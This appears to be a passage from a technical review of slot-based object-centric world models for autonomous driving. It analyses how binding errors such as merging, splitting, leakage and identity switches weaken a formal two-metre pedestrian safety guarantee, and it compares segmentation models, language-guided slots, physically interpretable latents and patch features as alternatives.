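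The drop could mean that much of the information about an object lies in other slots. The language model may also use other slots for context, as a person might use the road to recognise a distant car. Or the metric may pick the wrong slots, because it measures influence by the gradient, which is how much the output changes when a slot changes slightly. Suppose an output equals 2a + 50b, where a = 10 comes from the pedestrian's slot and b = 0.01 from the background's. The pedestrian's slot contributes 20 and the background's 0.5, but the background ranks first by gradient, 50 to 2.

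Singh and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, which add up a slot's effect as it changes from a neutral starting value to its actual one. In the example, this method would rank the pedestrian's slot first, but on the real models it gave even lower scores, such as 9.5% for mFRESA. The two methods ranked six models similarly (rank correlation 0.77), so AwGA is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much information is in the wrong slots. So far, AwGA covers only still images.

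### Changing one object at a time

An intervention test changes one thing and measures what else moves. With a simulator, an auditor could test whether a pedestrian's slot depends on a car as follows:

1. Render a scene with both, encode it, and use the masks to find each one's slot.
2. Render the same scene again with different random noise. The movement in the pedestrian's slot and position readout is the noise level.
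3. Move only the car, without letting it hide, shade or reflect the pedestrian, and encode the new image.
4. Match the slots to the objects again, since their order may have changed.
5. Compare the movement in the pedestrian's slot and readout with the noise level.

If the second rendering shifts the pedestrian's estimated position by 3 cm and moving the car shifts it by 40 cm, the readout depends on the car. Repeating the test with the car at many distances would show where the error is largest.

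Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish (2026), in *EditCLEVR*, ran a similar test on rendered scenes of three to six simple solids. In each pair of images, one object changes its colour, material, size or shape, or nothing changes except the rendering noise. If dⱼ is the distance that object j's vector moves, the edited object's share of the movement is

locality = d_edited / Σⱼ dⱼ.

If every vector moved equally, the average share would be about 0.24. DINOSAUR's slots scored 0.37. Replacing the slots with features averaged under each object's true mask gave 0.39, so even perfect masks did not confine the change to the edited object. Noise may explain much of this, because the true-mask vectors moved by an average of 0.24 even with no edit, on a scale where each vector has length 1. A locality score can show leakage only after this noise is subtracted.

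A stricter test reads out every attribute of every object and passes a pair only if the edited attribute changes to its correct new value and nothing else changes. DINOSAUR passed on 69% of pairs, and the original Slot Attention on 12.5%. When the edits involved unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape, DINOSAUR passed on only 14%. With true masks and features from the same pretrained network, the pass rate still fell from 86% to 31%, so many of these errors don't come from the masks.

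Stability alone can mislead, because a vector that never changes is stable but carries no information about the scene. In Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish's experiments, the method whose vectors changed least between identical scenes passed the stricter test on only 21% of familiar pairs.

Auditors can also alter or remove slots and measure how the model's output changes. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) removed one slot at a time from a model that makes yes-or-no predictions about physics videos. Removing the relevant object's slot changed the prediction's score by 0.677 on average, while removing an irrelevant slot changed it by 0.174. The model therefore relied mainly on the relevant object's slot, but removing an irrelevant one still had about a quarter as much effect.

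The drawback of removing a slot is that the model may never have been trained on a scene with one missing. In the same experiment, removing the relevant object raised false positives from 124 to 240, so it did not simply make the model predict "no" more often. Replacing the car's slot with a car's slot from another scene gives the model a more familiar input. If the pedestrian's readout depends only on the pedestrian's slot, this swap can't change that readout at the current step, so the auditor should look for changes in later predicted steps.

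Some of those later changes will be correct. A pedestrian may really step back when a car comes closer, so the auditor has to compare the prediction with what happens in the simulator under the same change.

A weaker test, from *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects* (2024), also works on models without slots. It changes one object and checks whether a linear classifier can identify that object from the change in the latent state. Suppose moving the car changes two latent variables by 5 and 1, and moving the pedestrian changes them by 1 and 5. The classifier can easily distinguish these changes, although both variables respond to both objects. A model could therefore pass this test even if its pedestrian readout shifts when the car moves.

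Real footage sometimes contains changes that can serve as interventions. For example, a fixed roadside camera may record a pedestrian standing still at the kerb while cars drive past. If the pedestrian's estimated position moves with the traffic, even after the auditor excludes frames in which a car hides or shades the pedestrian, then the estimate depends on the cars.

### When slots provably recover objects

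Brady and colleagues proved that under certain conditions each slot recovers exactly one object. They treat an image as the output of an unknown generator f, whose input is a group of variables zₖ, such as position, size and colour, for each object. The generator must be smooth, and it must be invertible so that the image determines every variable. It must also have two other properties.

**Compositionality** means that each pixel in a scene depends on at most one object. For example, a pixel that changes with the car's variables cannot also change with the pedestrian's. The same pixel can depend on different objects in different scenes.

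**Irreducibility** means that nobody can divide an object's pixels into two groups that share no information. Brady and colleagues measure information by the rank of the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every variable. For any division of an object's pixels into groups A and B,

rank(J over A and B together) < rank(J over A) + rank(J over B).

If a car's only variable is its position along the road, changing that position moves both the front and the rear. Each half has rank 1, and so does the whole car, so the inequality holds. A car and a pedestrian who move independently have rank 1 each and rank 2 together, so the inequality fails and they count as two objects.

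If the generator has both properties, the model's encoder is smooth and invertible, and its decoder is compositional, then by the theorem each slot is an invertible function of exactly one object's variables. The slots may be in a different order from the objects and use different coordinates. A suitable readout can still recover everything about a slot's object, but no readout can recover more about the other objects than that object's state implies. The objects' variables may be correlated, but every combination of their values must be possible. The model must also have exactly as many latent variables as the scene.

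To measure how far a decoder is from compositional, Brady and colleagues use the compositional contrast:

C = Σₙ Σₖ<ⱼ ‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖ × ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖

For each pixel, the contrast multiplies the pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to another, then adds these products over all pairs of slots. A pixel with sensitivities of 2 and 0.1 contributes 0.2, and one with sensitivities of 2 and 0 contributes nothing. The contrast is zero only if every pixel depends on at most one slot. The theorem's result holds if reconstruction is perfect, the contrast is zero, and the generator meets the theorem's conditions.

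Existing models usually violate the condition on the number of variables. In one experiment, Brady and colleagues described each object by five properties but gave each slot 16 numbers. Models with lower reconstruction error and lower contrast generally had better slot identifiability scores, as the theory predicts. But their slots also held information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. Any part of a slot that the decoder ignores affects neither the masks nor the contrast, so only a probe can find what it holds. GOLeWM has 128 numbers per slot and no decoder, so the theorem does not apply to it and nobody can calculate its contrast.

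Street scenes violate other conditions:

- **Occlusion** makes pixels along the border between two objects depend on both. A completely hidden pedestrian also breaks invertibility, because the image doesn't determine where they are.
- **Shadows** make a pixel on a pedestrian's coat depend on the van that shades it as well as on the pedestrian.
- **Reflections and glass** have the same effect, as when a shop window shows both its own surface and a passing car.

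A more technical problem is that slots are interchangeable. Putting the same objects in a different order produces the same image, so the generator isn't strictly invertible. Brady and colleagues expect that the theory can be adapted to handle this.

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the condition that each pixel depends on one object. Objects may interact, as long as the parts of a single object interact in a more complex way than separate objects do. The paper measures complexity by derivatives. At order 0, no pixel depends on two objects, as in the 2023 result. At order 1, a pixel can be a sum of separate contributions from several objects. At order 2, it can also include products of two objects' variables. For example, a shaded coat's brightness might be the coat's own brightness multiplied by the fraction of light that a van lets through. The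 proofs cover orders 0 to 2 and no longer require every combination of objects to occur in the data.

This covers simple versions of shadows and reflections. Occlusion is harder because a pixel switches abruptly from showing the pedestrian to showing the car, which a sum or product of smooth terms describes poorly. None of these results make it possible to recover a hidden pedestrian from a single image.

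The 2024 paper also used two scores to test several models on CLEVR6, a dataset of rendered scenes with two to six solids, shadows and reflections. The first score measures how well masks made by assigning each pixel to the slot that affects it most match the true objects. The second, the Jacobian interaction score, is the average share of a pixel's sensitivity to all slots that comes from the most influential one.

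| Encoder and decoder | Mask score | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, each slot decoded separately | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, Transformer decoder | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer encoder and decoder, no penalties | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| The same, with a penalty on latent capacity | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| The same, with penalties on capacity and interaction | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The two Slot Attention models have nearly equal mask scores, but with the Transformer decoder, more than a third of an average pixel's sensitivity is to slots other than its main one. Decoding slots separately nearly eliminates this sharing, but the model that does this failed to reproduce reflections between objects. Penalising unused capacity helped the plain Transformer most, which fits the theorem's condition on the number of latent variables. Engineers could try the same penalty on a world model's slots,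 then probe each slot again to see whether the penalty removed information about neighbouring objects.

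## How binding errors weaken a safety guarantee

The two-metre formula protects real people only if five conditions on slots and readouts hold, and every kind of binding error breaks at least one of them. No published work appears to trace these errors through a formula over slots, so the analysis here is original. Its probabilities and distances are worked examples, not measurements.

### When the formula has nothing to check

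Suppose a pedestrian shares the car's slot and the class readout labels that slot "car". The formula applies only to slots labelled as people, and there are none, so it holds no matter how close the pedestrian is. The same happens if the pedestrian shares the background's slot and the readout returns "no object".

The margin ρ is even more misleading than the yes-or-no answer. It is the smallest distance over all person slots, minus two metres, and by the usual convention it is infinite when there are no person slots. A planner that selects plans with large margins would therefore favour those in which the model no longer has a person slot for the pedestrian.

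The planner would also have many chances to find such an error. If predicted slots lose the pedestrian in 1% of rollouts, independently of each other, the chance that this happens in at least one of 300 candidate plans is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. The error rate measured on ordinary driving may be far lower than the rate among the plans that the planner selects.

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a related problem with a robot's obstacle detector. Correcting the detector changes the robot's route, so the robot sees obstacles from viewpoints that were rare in the data used to make the correction. In simulation, a detector corrected using average errors across viewpoints missed obstacles at more than the permitted rate at every setting they tried.

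Merging can also make the distance wrong even when the class is right. If pedestrians at 1.5 m and 4.5 m share a slot, a readout that returns their average distance gives 3 m, and the formula holds for that value.

### When splitting is safe

Splitting an object can hide a violation if the distance readout uses centres. For example, a vehicle, treated as a point, is at the origin, and a person nearby is carrying a four-metre ladder, which the specification counts as part of the person. The model splits the person and ladder into two fragments, centred at (1, 1) and (1, −1) in metres. Each fragment's centre is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 m, from the vehicle, but the centre of the whole object, at (1, 0), is only 1 m away. The whole object breaks a rule that centres must stay at least 1.2 m from the vehicle, but both fragments satisfy it.

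This happens because the centre of the whole is an average of the fragments' centres, and an average can lie closer to the vehicle than any of the points behind it. Nearest points don't have this problem:

dist(whole object, v) = minimum over its fragments of dist(fragment, v)

With a nearest-point readout, checking every fragment of a person gives the same answer as checking the whole person, provided the fragments together cover the person and the class readout labels each one a person. If it labels the legs "no object", a foot 1.9 m from the car goes unchecked, while the torso passes the check at 2.2 m.

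When a rule counts people, the effect of a binding error depends on whether the rule sets a maximum or a minimum. If a footbridge may hold at most four people and the model splits one of four people into two slots, the count is five and the rule raises a false alarm. If five people are on the bridge and the model merges two into one slot, the count is four and the violation goes undetected. A minimum reverses this. If a machine may run only while two supervisors are present, splitting a lone supervisor into two slots hides the violation. A split and a merger in the same frame can also cancel out, so a correct count is weak evidence of correct binding.

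### Leakage and identity switches

Leakage does the most damage in unusual situations. Suppose pedestrians in the training footage usually keep 3 m from passing cars, and the distance readout has learned to add 70% of the actual distance to 30% of this usual distance. The readout is correct for a pedestrian at 3 m, so the average error on ordinary footage is small. But it places a pedestrian at 1.7 m at 0.7 × 1.7 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.09 m, and the formula holds because it uses this larger distance.

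An identity switch can spoil the prediction by mixing two slots' histories. If two people one metre apart swap slots between frames 0.04 seconds apart, each slot's history implies a speed of 25 m/s, about 56 mph.

Rules with memory can also follow the wrong object. In a KITTI clip from Paudel and colleagues, a cyclist passes in front of a car, and SlotContrast's slot for the car moves onto the cyclist.

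### What 99% binding is worth

Consider a two-second check with five objects and 50 frames, which contains 250 object-frames (one object in one frame). Suppose the model binds each object correctly 99% of the time, much better than current slot models manage on real video. If errors are independent, the chance that every binding holds is

0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

Dalrymple and colleagues' formula (1 − ε)ⁿ allows for one possible error per time step. If each object has its own chance of error at each step, the exponent becomes the number of steps times the number of objects, so the guarantee weakens faster in crowded scenes.

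To keep the total chance of a binding failure below 0.1%, an engineer can divide that allowance equally among the object-frames. Each one gets 0.001/250, or four in a million. To support such a rate at 95% confidence with no errors observed, the number of trials n has to satisfy

(1 − 0.000004)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which requires about 750,000 independent, error-free trials.

Dividing the allowance is valid even if errors aren't independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual chances. Multiplying 0.99 by itself 250 times is valid only if errors are independent, or at least if the 99% holds regardless of earlier errors. The trial count also requires independent trials.

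The table shows how much the pattern of errors matters. Every row has the same 1% error rate. The last column assumes that one person is too close for ten frames and that a binding failure always hides that person.

| Pattern of errors | All 250 bindings hold | The violation goes unseen throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every object-frame | 8% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Independent for each person, lasting the whole run | 95% | 1% |
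| Everyone at once, as in thick fog | 99% | 1% |

Assuming that binding errors are independent may lead us to underestimate how often binding is perfect. It also makes a completely hidden violation look almost impossible, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Video frames are not independent. If a model loses a dark coat against a dark wall in one frame, it will probably lose it in the next. A camera that records 25 frames per second with five people in view collects 750,000 object-frames in 100 minutes, but those minutes may contain only one kind of light and weather. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, make the same point about object detectors. A particular kind of weather lasts for minutes and may be rare in the calibration images, so the conditions a car meets are not a random draw from those images.

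The whole run is a better unit. Supporting a failure rate of 0.1% per run takes about 3,000 error-free runs, which contain the same 750,000 object-frames. It then doesn't matter how closely related the frames within a run are, but the runs must be independent samples of the conditions in which the system will operate.

### The guarantee as a sum

Three things can put a person within two metres of the car after a check. The plan may violate the formula in the model's own prediction, if the verifier guarantees only a low probability of violation. The dynamics may predict movements that don't happen. Or a binding or readout may fail, so that the formula is not about the real people. If none of these occurs, everyone is at least two metres away, so

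P(real violation) ≤ P(violation within the model) + P(dynamics error) + P(binding failure).

This sum does not assume that the errors are independent. With values of 0.01%, 0.5% and 2%, it comes to 2.51%. A proof that reduces the first term to zero lowers the total only to 2.5%. With the independent 1% errors above, the binding term alone is 92%, which makes the guarantee worthless. All three terms must also apply to the plans that the planner chooses, not to random plans.

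*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides a guarantee in a similar way. The method records how often a vision system gives each estimate in each true state, and puts a confidence interval around each frequency. A model checker then finds the highest probability of a violation, β, that these intervals allow. The intervals also have a probability α of missing the real system because the data were unrepresentative.

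For a new environment, they collect fresh runs, treating each whole run as one independent sample, and calculate the probability γ that the environment's error frequencies fall outside the old intervals. They recommend summarising the result by the median over all states, because states with little data distort the minimum. This is a weakness for a street, where the median could look good even if the few states in which a pedestrian is close to the car fit badly. They tested the method on a synthetic task and a simulated car climbing a hill, not on slots.

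### Which terms have proven bounds

No theorem gives the probability that a trained slot encoder binds correctly. Brady and colleagues' theorem covers only perfect reconstruction and zero compositional contrast, so it can't be used to predict how many objects a model with a small error will lose. Wiedemer and colleagues restate the result for training data that cover only part of the possible scenes, but also only for an exact optimum. Auditors therefore have to measure the binding term.

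The dynamics term does have a bound, under strong conditions. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, compare a real environment with a learned model that has a finite number of latent states. Let L be the average error in the model's probabilities for the next latent state, and let γ now be a discount factor below 1, which gives later events less weight. For an event such as a collision, the discounted probabilities in the model and in reality differ on average by at most

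γL / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the bound is about 0.1, or ten percentage points. Estimating L to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 2.2 million steps by Hoeffding's inequality. The standard form of the inequality assumes independent samples, so consecutive video frames may again provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples would.

The bound is also an average over the situations the agent usually meets. For two situations that share a latent state, the bound grows in inverse proportion to how often each one occurs, so it is loose for rare ones.

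The most important condition for slots is that situations sharing a latent state must have the same labels, such as "person within two metres". An encoder that absorbs a pedestrian into the background could break this condition by giving the same latent state to an occupied street and an empty one. Delgrange and colleagues satisfy it by taking the labels as known and writing them into the latent state. In a slot model, the labels have to come from the slots, so the theorem assumes what an audit of binding is meant to establish.

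In his later research agenda, Delgrange describes current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often static. He proposes updating them as the agent collects data, and limiting how far ahead the agent plans where the estimated error is large.

Another line of work avoids the binding problem by generating images from states instead of inferring states from images. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, the world model starts from the true state and renders the image that the controller would see. The verifier considers every lighting condition within a set range at every step, so its proof holds without assuming that frames are independent. But the proof applies to the real system only as far as the rendered images match the camera's, which the paper tests on held-out images but does not prove. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic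 World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) also replaces the camera with a learned renderer, but it produces only one image for each state and so leaves out changes in lighting.

### Defences while the system runs

One defence is to require evidence that the road is clear, instead of evidence that a person is there. The planner may use only regions that some test has identified as clear road, and it treats everything else as an obstacle. A pedestrian whom the class readout misses would then usually still block the plan. Poor reconstruction can reveal some regions that the slots don't explain, but a background slot may reconstruct a pedestrian quite well. The test for clear road should therefore not depend on the slots alone.

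The robot in Dixit and colleagues' experiments plans by dividing space into free, occupied and unknown. The researchers also enlarge the detector's boxes by a calibrated margin. In each of about 400 environments with labelled obstacles, they find the smallest margin at which the enlarged boxes cover every obstacle from every sampled viewpoint. This margin accounts for missed obstacles, because if the detector misses a chair, another box has to grow until it covers the chair. They then choose a margin large enough for nearly all the environments. Each environment is one sample, so the views within it need not be independent. Engineers could calibrate slot masks similarly, but the guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, not moving ones such as pedestrians.

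A consistency monitor checks for changes that real objects can't make. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest checking that objects don't "teleport" between frames and that every three-dimensional box contains at least one laser-scanner reading. Balakrishnan and colleagues require that any object detected away from the image's edges with over 80% confidence was also detected in the previous frame with over 70% confidence. A useful addition for slots is a check that the number of person slots falls only when someone has left the view or gone behind something. These checks can catch a pedestrian who disappears into the car's slot, but not one who never had a separate slot, because then there is no change to detect.

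A separate detector can find a person whom the slot model misses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail at a rate of at most 1/n². If two systems each miss 1% of people independently, both will miss 0.01% of people. But if half of each system's misses are the same people, hidden by fog, both will miss about 0.5%, fifty times as many. A slot model and a detector that use the same camera are likely to share many failures, so a laser scanner or radar would probably be a better second source.

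The detector's guarantee also has to count people it never detects, and some published guarantees cover only the objects it found. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, developed a method called SeqCRC that does count them. It uses labelled images to set the confidence threshold above which the detector reports an object. Taylor and colleagues apply this step separately to each weather condition. With n calibration images and a permitted miss rate α, they use the highest threshold that satisfies

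n/(n + 1) × average share of objects missed + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Even a detector that misses nothing needs 999 calibration images to meet a limit of 0.1%, because of the second term. Taylor and colleagues used a much looser limit of 20%. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night. Thresholds calibrated for night brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so a car that stopped whenever this detector disagreed with its slots would hardly move at night.

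They therefore propose choosing the trade-off directly. If λ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, the system should keep every detection whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). The cautious version of the two-metre formula applies to any slot with at least a 5% probability of being a person, so it accepts up to 19 false alarms to avoid one miss, provided the probabilities are accurate.

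When the sources conflict, the system needs a safe response. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check the world model's assumptions during driving and switch to a backup system before those assumptions fail. The backup follows a smaller set of core safety rules. For the two-metre rule, it could slow the car to a stop.

Stopping works only if the disagreement appears early enough. A car at 30 mph that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 13 metres to stop. If the two sources wrongly disagree in one frame in 10,000, a car with a camera running at 25 frames per second would stop about every seven minutes. Waiting for five consecutive frames of disagreement would prevent many of these stops, but the car travels another 2.7 metres in that time.

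## Other ways to obtain object-level units

If a slot model makes binding errors too often for a useful guarantee, an auditor can look for another source of object-level units. The main candidates are segmentation models, slots guided by language, latent variables tied to physical quantities, and models with no explicit objects.

### Segmentation models

A segmentation model learns to outline the objects in an image by training on images whose objects are already outlined. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that such models have largely solved object separation, the problem slots were designed to solve. They tested High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES), trained on about 151,000 images, and Segment Anything (SAM), trained on 11 million. Neither had trained on the rendered MOVi scenes used for the test. Each cell gives FG-ARI, then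 mBO.

| Model | Type | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | Slots | 66.9 / 43.6 | 67.6 / 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | Slots | 67.0 / 34.5 | 71.1 / 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Slots | 73.3 / 44.2 | 71.1 / 29.9 |
| HQES | Segmentation | 79.3 / 65.4 | 87.2 / 63.8 |
| SAM | Segmentation | 79.7 / 73.5 | 84.7 / 69.7 |

On the crowded MOVi-E scenes, the segmentation models have more than twice the mBO of the best slot model. This matters for distant pedestrians, because mBO counts small objects as much as large ones.

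A mask is only an outline, so Rubinstein and colleagues also built a method, OCCAM, that turns masks into object vectors:

1. A segmentation model outlines everything in the image.
2. For each mask, OCCAM paints the rest of the image grey, crops to the object and enlarges the result.
3. A pretrained image encoder turns each crop into a vector.
4. OCCAM selects the crop most likely to show the main object, and a classifier labels it.

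On Waterbirds, a photograph dataset in which some birds appear in front of the wrong habitat, OCCAM raised accuracy on the hardest group from 83.6% to 96.0% with HQES masks and to 92.1% with FT-DINOSAUR masks. However, it used the true label to get these figures, selecting the crop with the highest probability of that label. When it instead selected the crop on which several classifiers were most certain, which doesn't require the true label, the HQES figure fell to 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, another dataset with misleading backgrounds, this label-free method scored 88.6%, below the 91.9% for unmasked images.

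The two-metre rule applies to every segment, so it doesn't need the selection step. But the classifier then has to label each segment correctly, including the lampposts and patches of road.

OCCAM's crops have a major advantage for an audit because the encoder receives only one object's pixels, so the resulting vector can hold almost nothing about the object's neighbours. Some information about them can still get in through the outline, for example when a car hides a pedestrian's legs. Cropping also discards the object's position and size, so a distance readout has to take these from the mask and the camera's known geometry. The encoder must run once per object, so a busy street with forty objects requires forty runs per frame.

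### Good masks with poor vectors

One experiment in *Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of a slot's mask from the quality of its vector. The researchers kept each slot's mask but replaced its vector with the average of the DINOv2 patch features inside the mask. They then trained linear readouts for category and position on COCO photographs. The position scores are R², the share of the variation in horizontal position that the readout explains.

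| Model | Slots | Category, slot vector | Category, averaged patches | Position, slot vector | Position, averaged patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 7 | 62.8% | 62.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 7 | 49.1% | 61.2% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 64 | 66.4% | 74.6% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 144 | 68.9% | 77.7% | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Dey and colleagues conclude that encoding an object into a slot loses information. The table shows a clear loss for FT-DINOSAUR and none for DINOSAUR, so the loss seems to depend on how the model was trained. FT-DINOSAUR has the better masks, so an auditor who compared only masks would choose the model with the worse category readout.

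Better masks did help when the vectors were equally good. A language model answered questions about images better with FT-DINOSAUR's masks than with DINOSAUR's when both were used with averaged patches.

The position scores are poor for every version. An R² of 0.50 means a typical error of √(1 − 0.50), or 71% of the spread in positions, and an R² of 0.72 means 53%. Part of the error may come from slots that cover the wrong region. Taking the position directly from the mask would avoid the readout on recorded frames, but it would not correct a bad mask.

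Segmentation models also form object vectors. SAM2, a version of SAM for video, stores an "object pointer" of 256 numbers for each object it segments, which helps it find the object again in later frames. Pistos and Papież (2026), in *Beyond the Encoder*, tested these pointers on medical scans of tumours. A linear classifier could predict the type of cancer from them, although the segmentation model had learned only to outline tumours. But some changes in how they prepared the scans substantially altered how much could be read from the pointers, while segmentation quality stayed similar. An auditor would therefore have to probe object pointers as thoroughly as slots, and results from tumour scans may not carry over to street scenes.

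### What slots offer in return

Slots can be trained without outlined objects, which helps when a system uses an unusual sensor or works among objects that no labelled dataset covers. This advantage is smaller in an audit, because the auditor needs some outlined footage anyway to score the slots. Rubinstein and colleagues also see no reason to insist on learning without labels when good segmentation models exist.

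A stronger argument for slots is that they can be trained together with the dynamics. SOLD's slots needed this joint training to represent lifted blocks. A frozen segmentation model can't adapt this way, but the auditor's tests of it stay valid for longer.

Segmentation models also work only on recorded camera frames, whereas a safety check needs objects in predicted states. Engineers could combine the two approaches by giving a slot predictor one vector per segment. This would probably reduce splits and mergers at the start of a rollout. The predicted vectors would still need testing, since the predictor passes information between them.

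### Following objects through a crowd

Segmenting a single image is easier than following people who disappear and return. *MOSEv2* (2025) is a dataset of crowded videos in which this happens often. In its main tests, the segmentation model gets a prompt for each target, such as a box in the first frame, and must follow it through the video. The best model, SAM2Long-L, scored 51.5% on a measure that combines region overlap with boundary accuracy, and 48.5% when it started from a single click.

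Those scores date from August 2025, and newer models such as SAM 3 have appeared since. But tracking objects through crowds still seems to require additions to the model. *Re-Prompting SAM 3 via Object Retrieval* (2026), which took third place in a competition on such videos, adds a step to SAM 3 that searches later frames for reliable views of the target and uses them, along with the first-frame mask, to improve later tracking.

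A monitor for the two-metre rule also has to cover pedestrians who appear after the first frame. If the segmentation model needs a prompt for each of them, a detector has to supply it, and the monitor won't check anyone the detector misses.

### Slots guided by language

*CTRL-O* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2025) builds on DINOSAUR and lets a user ask for a slot that holds a particular object. The query can be a category such as "cat" or a description such as "the orange bag on the skier's back". A language model turns the query into a vector, which CTRL-O adds to one slot's starting value. The remaining slots divide up the rest of the image.

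Adding the query is not enough, because a model can rebuild the image while ignoring it. CTRL-O therefore has an additional loss. For each guided slot i, it averages the image features, weighted by the slot's attention, and passes the result through a small network to get a vector zᵢ. If lᵢ is the slot's query vector, the loss is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(zᵢ · lᵢ/τ) / Σₜ exp(zᵢ · lₜ/τ) ],

where t runs over all the queries in the training batch and τ is a temperature. The loss is low when the region a slot attends to matches its own query better than the others. Didolkar and colleagues don't apply it to the slot vector itself, because that vector already contains the query and could match it without looking at the image.

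They measured how often a guided slot bound to the right object in COCO photographs:

| Version | Correct bindings |
|---|---|
| Query added to the starting slot | 8.1% |
| Query also given to the decoder | 10.1% |
| Starting slot and additional loss | 56.3% |
| Starting slot, decoder and additional loss | 61.3% |
| Starting slot, with training on true masks | 71.2% |

The full model scored 47.5 on FG-ARI, compared with 40.5 for DINOSAUR, but its mBO was about the same (27.2 to 27.7).

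Queries let a person decide what counts as one object, as do the boxes that SAVi can take in a video's first frame. In one example, separate queries picked out a skier, the skier's trousers and the skier's bag, so a query for "the man with the pram" might put the man and the pram in one slot.

The two-metre rule applies to every person, but the word "person" doesn't tell the model which of several people to choose. For the tests on COCO, Didolkar and colleagues therefore gave the model each object's centre as well as its category. On a street, another system would first have to find every pedestrian to supply their centres, and finding them is most of the problem.

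When a query describes something absent, the slot may bind to the wrong object, because the training queries describe objects that are in the image. On an empty road, for example, a slot queried for a person may bind to a signpost. If the check used the query as the slot's class, the car would brake for the signpost. A separate class readout would help catch this error, and the auditor should test the readout on empty scenes.

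### Latents tied to physical quantities

Engineers can also assign a physical meaning to some latent variables from the start. Peper and colleagues call a world model physically interpretable if its dynamics match the real physics after a readout that returns the smallest set of variables needed to fully describe the environment's dynamics. A specification can then refer directly to position or speed.

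Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, train such a model without exact measurements. Their method, PIWM, assumes that sensors such as GPS or radar give a rough range for each quantity. It draws samples from that range and trains the latent variable to match their average:

loss = ‖z − average of samples‖²

The assumed width of the range is a fraction δ of all the values the quantity can take. On a 40-metre stretch of road with δ = 10%, the centre of the range can be up to 2 metres from the true position, which is the whole safety distance. Such errors can average out over many training images if they fall equally on both sides, but a model trained with a sensor that always reads two metres too far would learn the same error.

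PIWM also uses known equations of motion and learns only their unknown constants, such as a car's length. It predicts each state from the previous two, which lets it calculate speed. Mao and colleagues report that it recovered the true constants with low error on the simulated Cart Pole and Lunar Lander tasks. It also predicted 30 steps ahead more accurately than models without physical equations on these tasks and on Donkey Car, a small racing-car platform.

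For a few well-understood objects, this may be the best option for formal verification, because the specification and the dynamics use the same variables. Streets are much harder because the definition assumes a fixed number of physical variables, whereas pedestrians come and go and follow no simple equation of motion. Moving objects that PIWM's equations leave out end up in the part of the latent state that stores visual detail. A pedestrian could therefore appear in the reconstructed image but not in the physical variables.

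Peper and colleagues also propose a separate decoder for each part of the image, because smaller decoders are easier to verify. They used SAM to divide Cart Pole and Lunar Lander images into three parts. This cut the number of parameters by 28% for Cart Pole and 78% for Lunar Lander, but increased the average reconstruction error by 81% and 63%, respectively. They acknowledge that the division becomes harder as the number of objects, such as cars and pedestrians, grows.

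### Patch features without grouping

A model can also use the patch features of a pretrained vision transformer without grouping them into objects. DINO-WM plans this way and often matches or beats slot models.

Patches also do slightly better than slots with language models. In Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues' experiments, ungrouped patches scored 104.1 on a standard caption metric and reached 49.3% accuracy on questions about images. The best slots, the 28 part slots of the top-down model, scored 100.2 and 48.6%. Seven ordinary DINOSAUR slots scored 99.3 and 47.5%, so slots lose little of the information these tasks need.

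The loss is larger when the task is to locate an object from a description. With one language model, Dey and colleagues measured 65.5% for DINOv2 patches and 43.9% for the best slot model built on the same network. This result matters more for a distance rule than the captioning results do.

With undivided patches, other objects can interfere with an answer. When Dey and colleagues blacked out everything unrelated to a question, Qwen-2.5-VL improved from 78.7% to 81.9% on questions about whether an object was present. They traced much of the interference to the language model that reads the patches. A person detector that reads all the patches at once could have a similar problem, so an auditor should test it with the surroundings changed.

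To write a rule about individual objects, an engineer still has to know which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, found that patch features contain much of this information. They trained a probe to estimate whether two patches, with features x and y, belong to the same object:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

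Here σ converts any number into a probability, and training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constant b. With DINOv2-Large, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects. MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, reached only 76.3%, so this ability depends on the training method.

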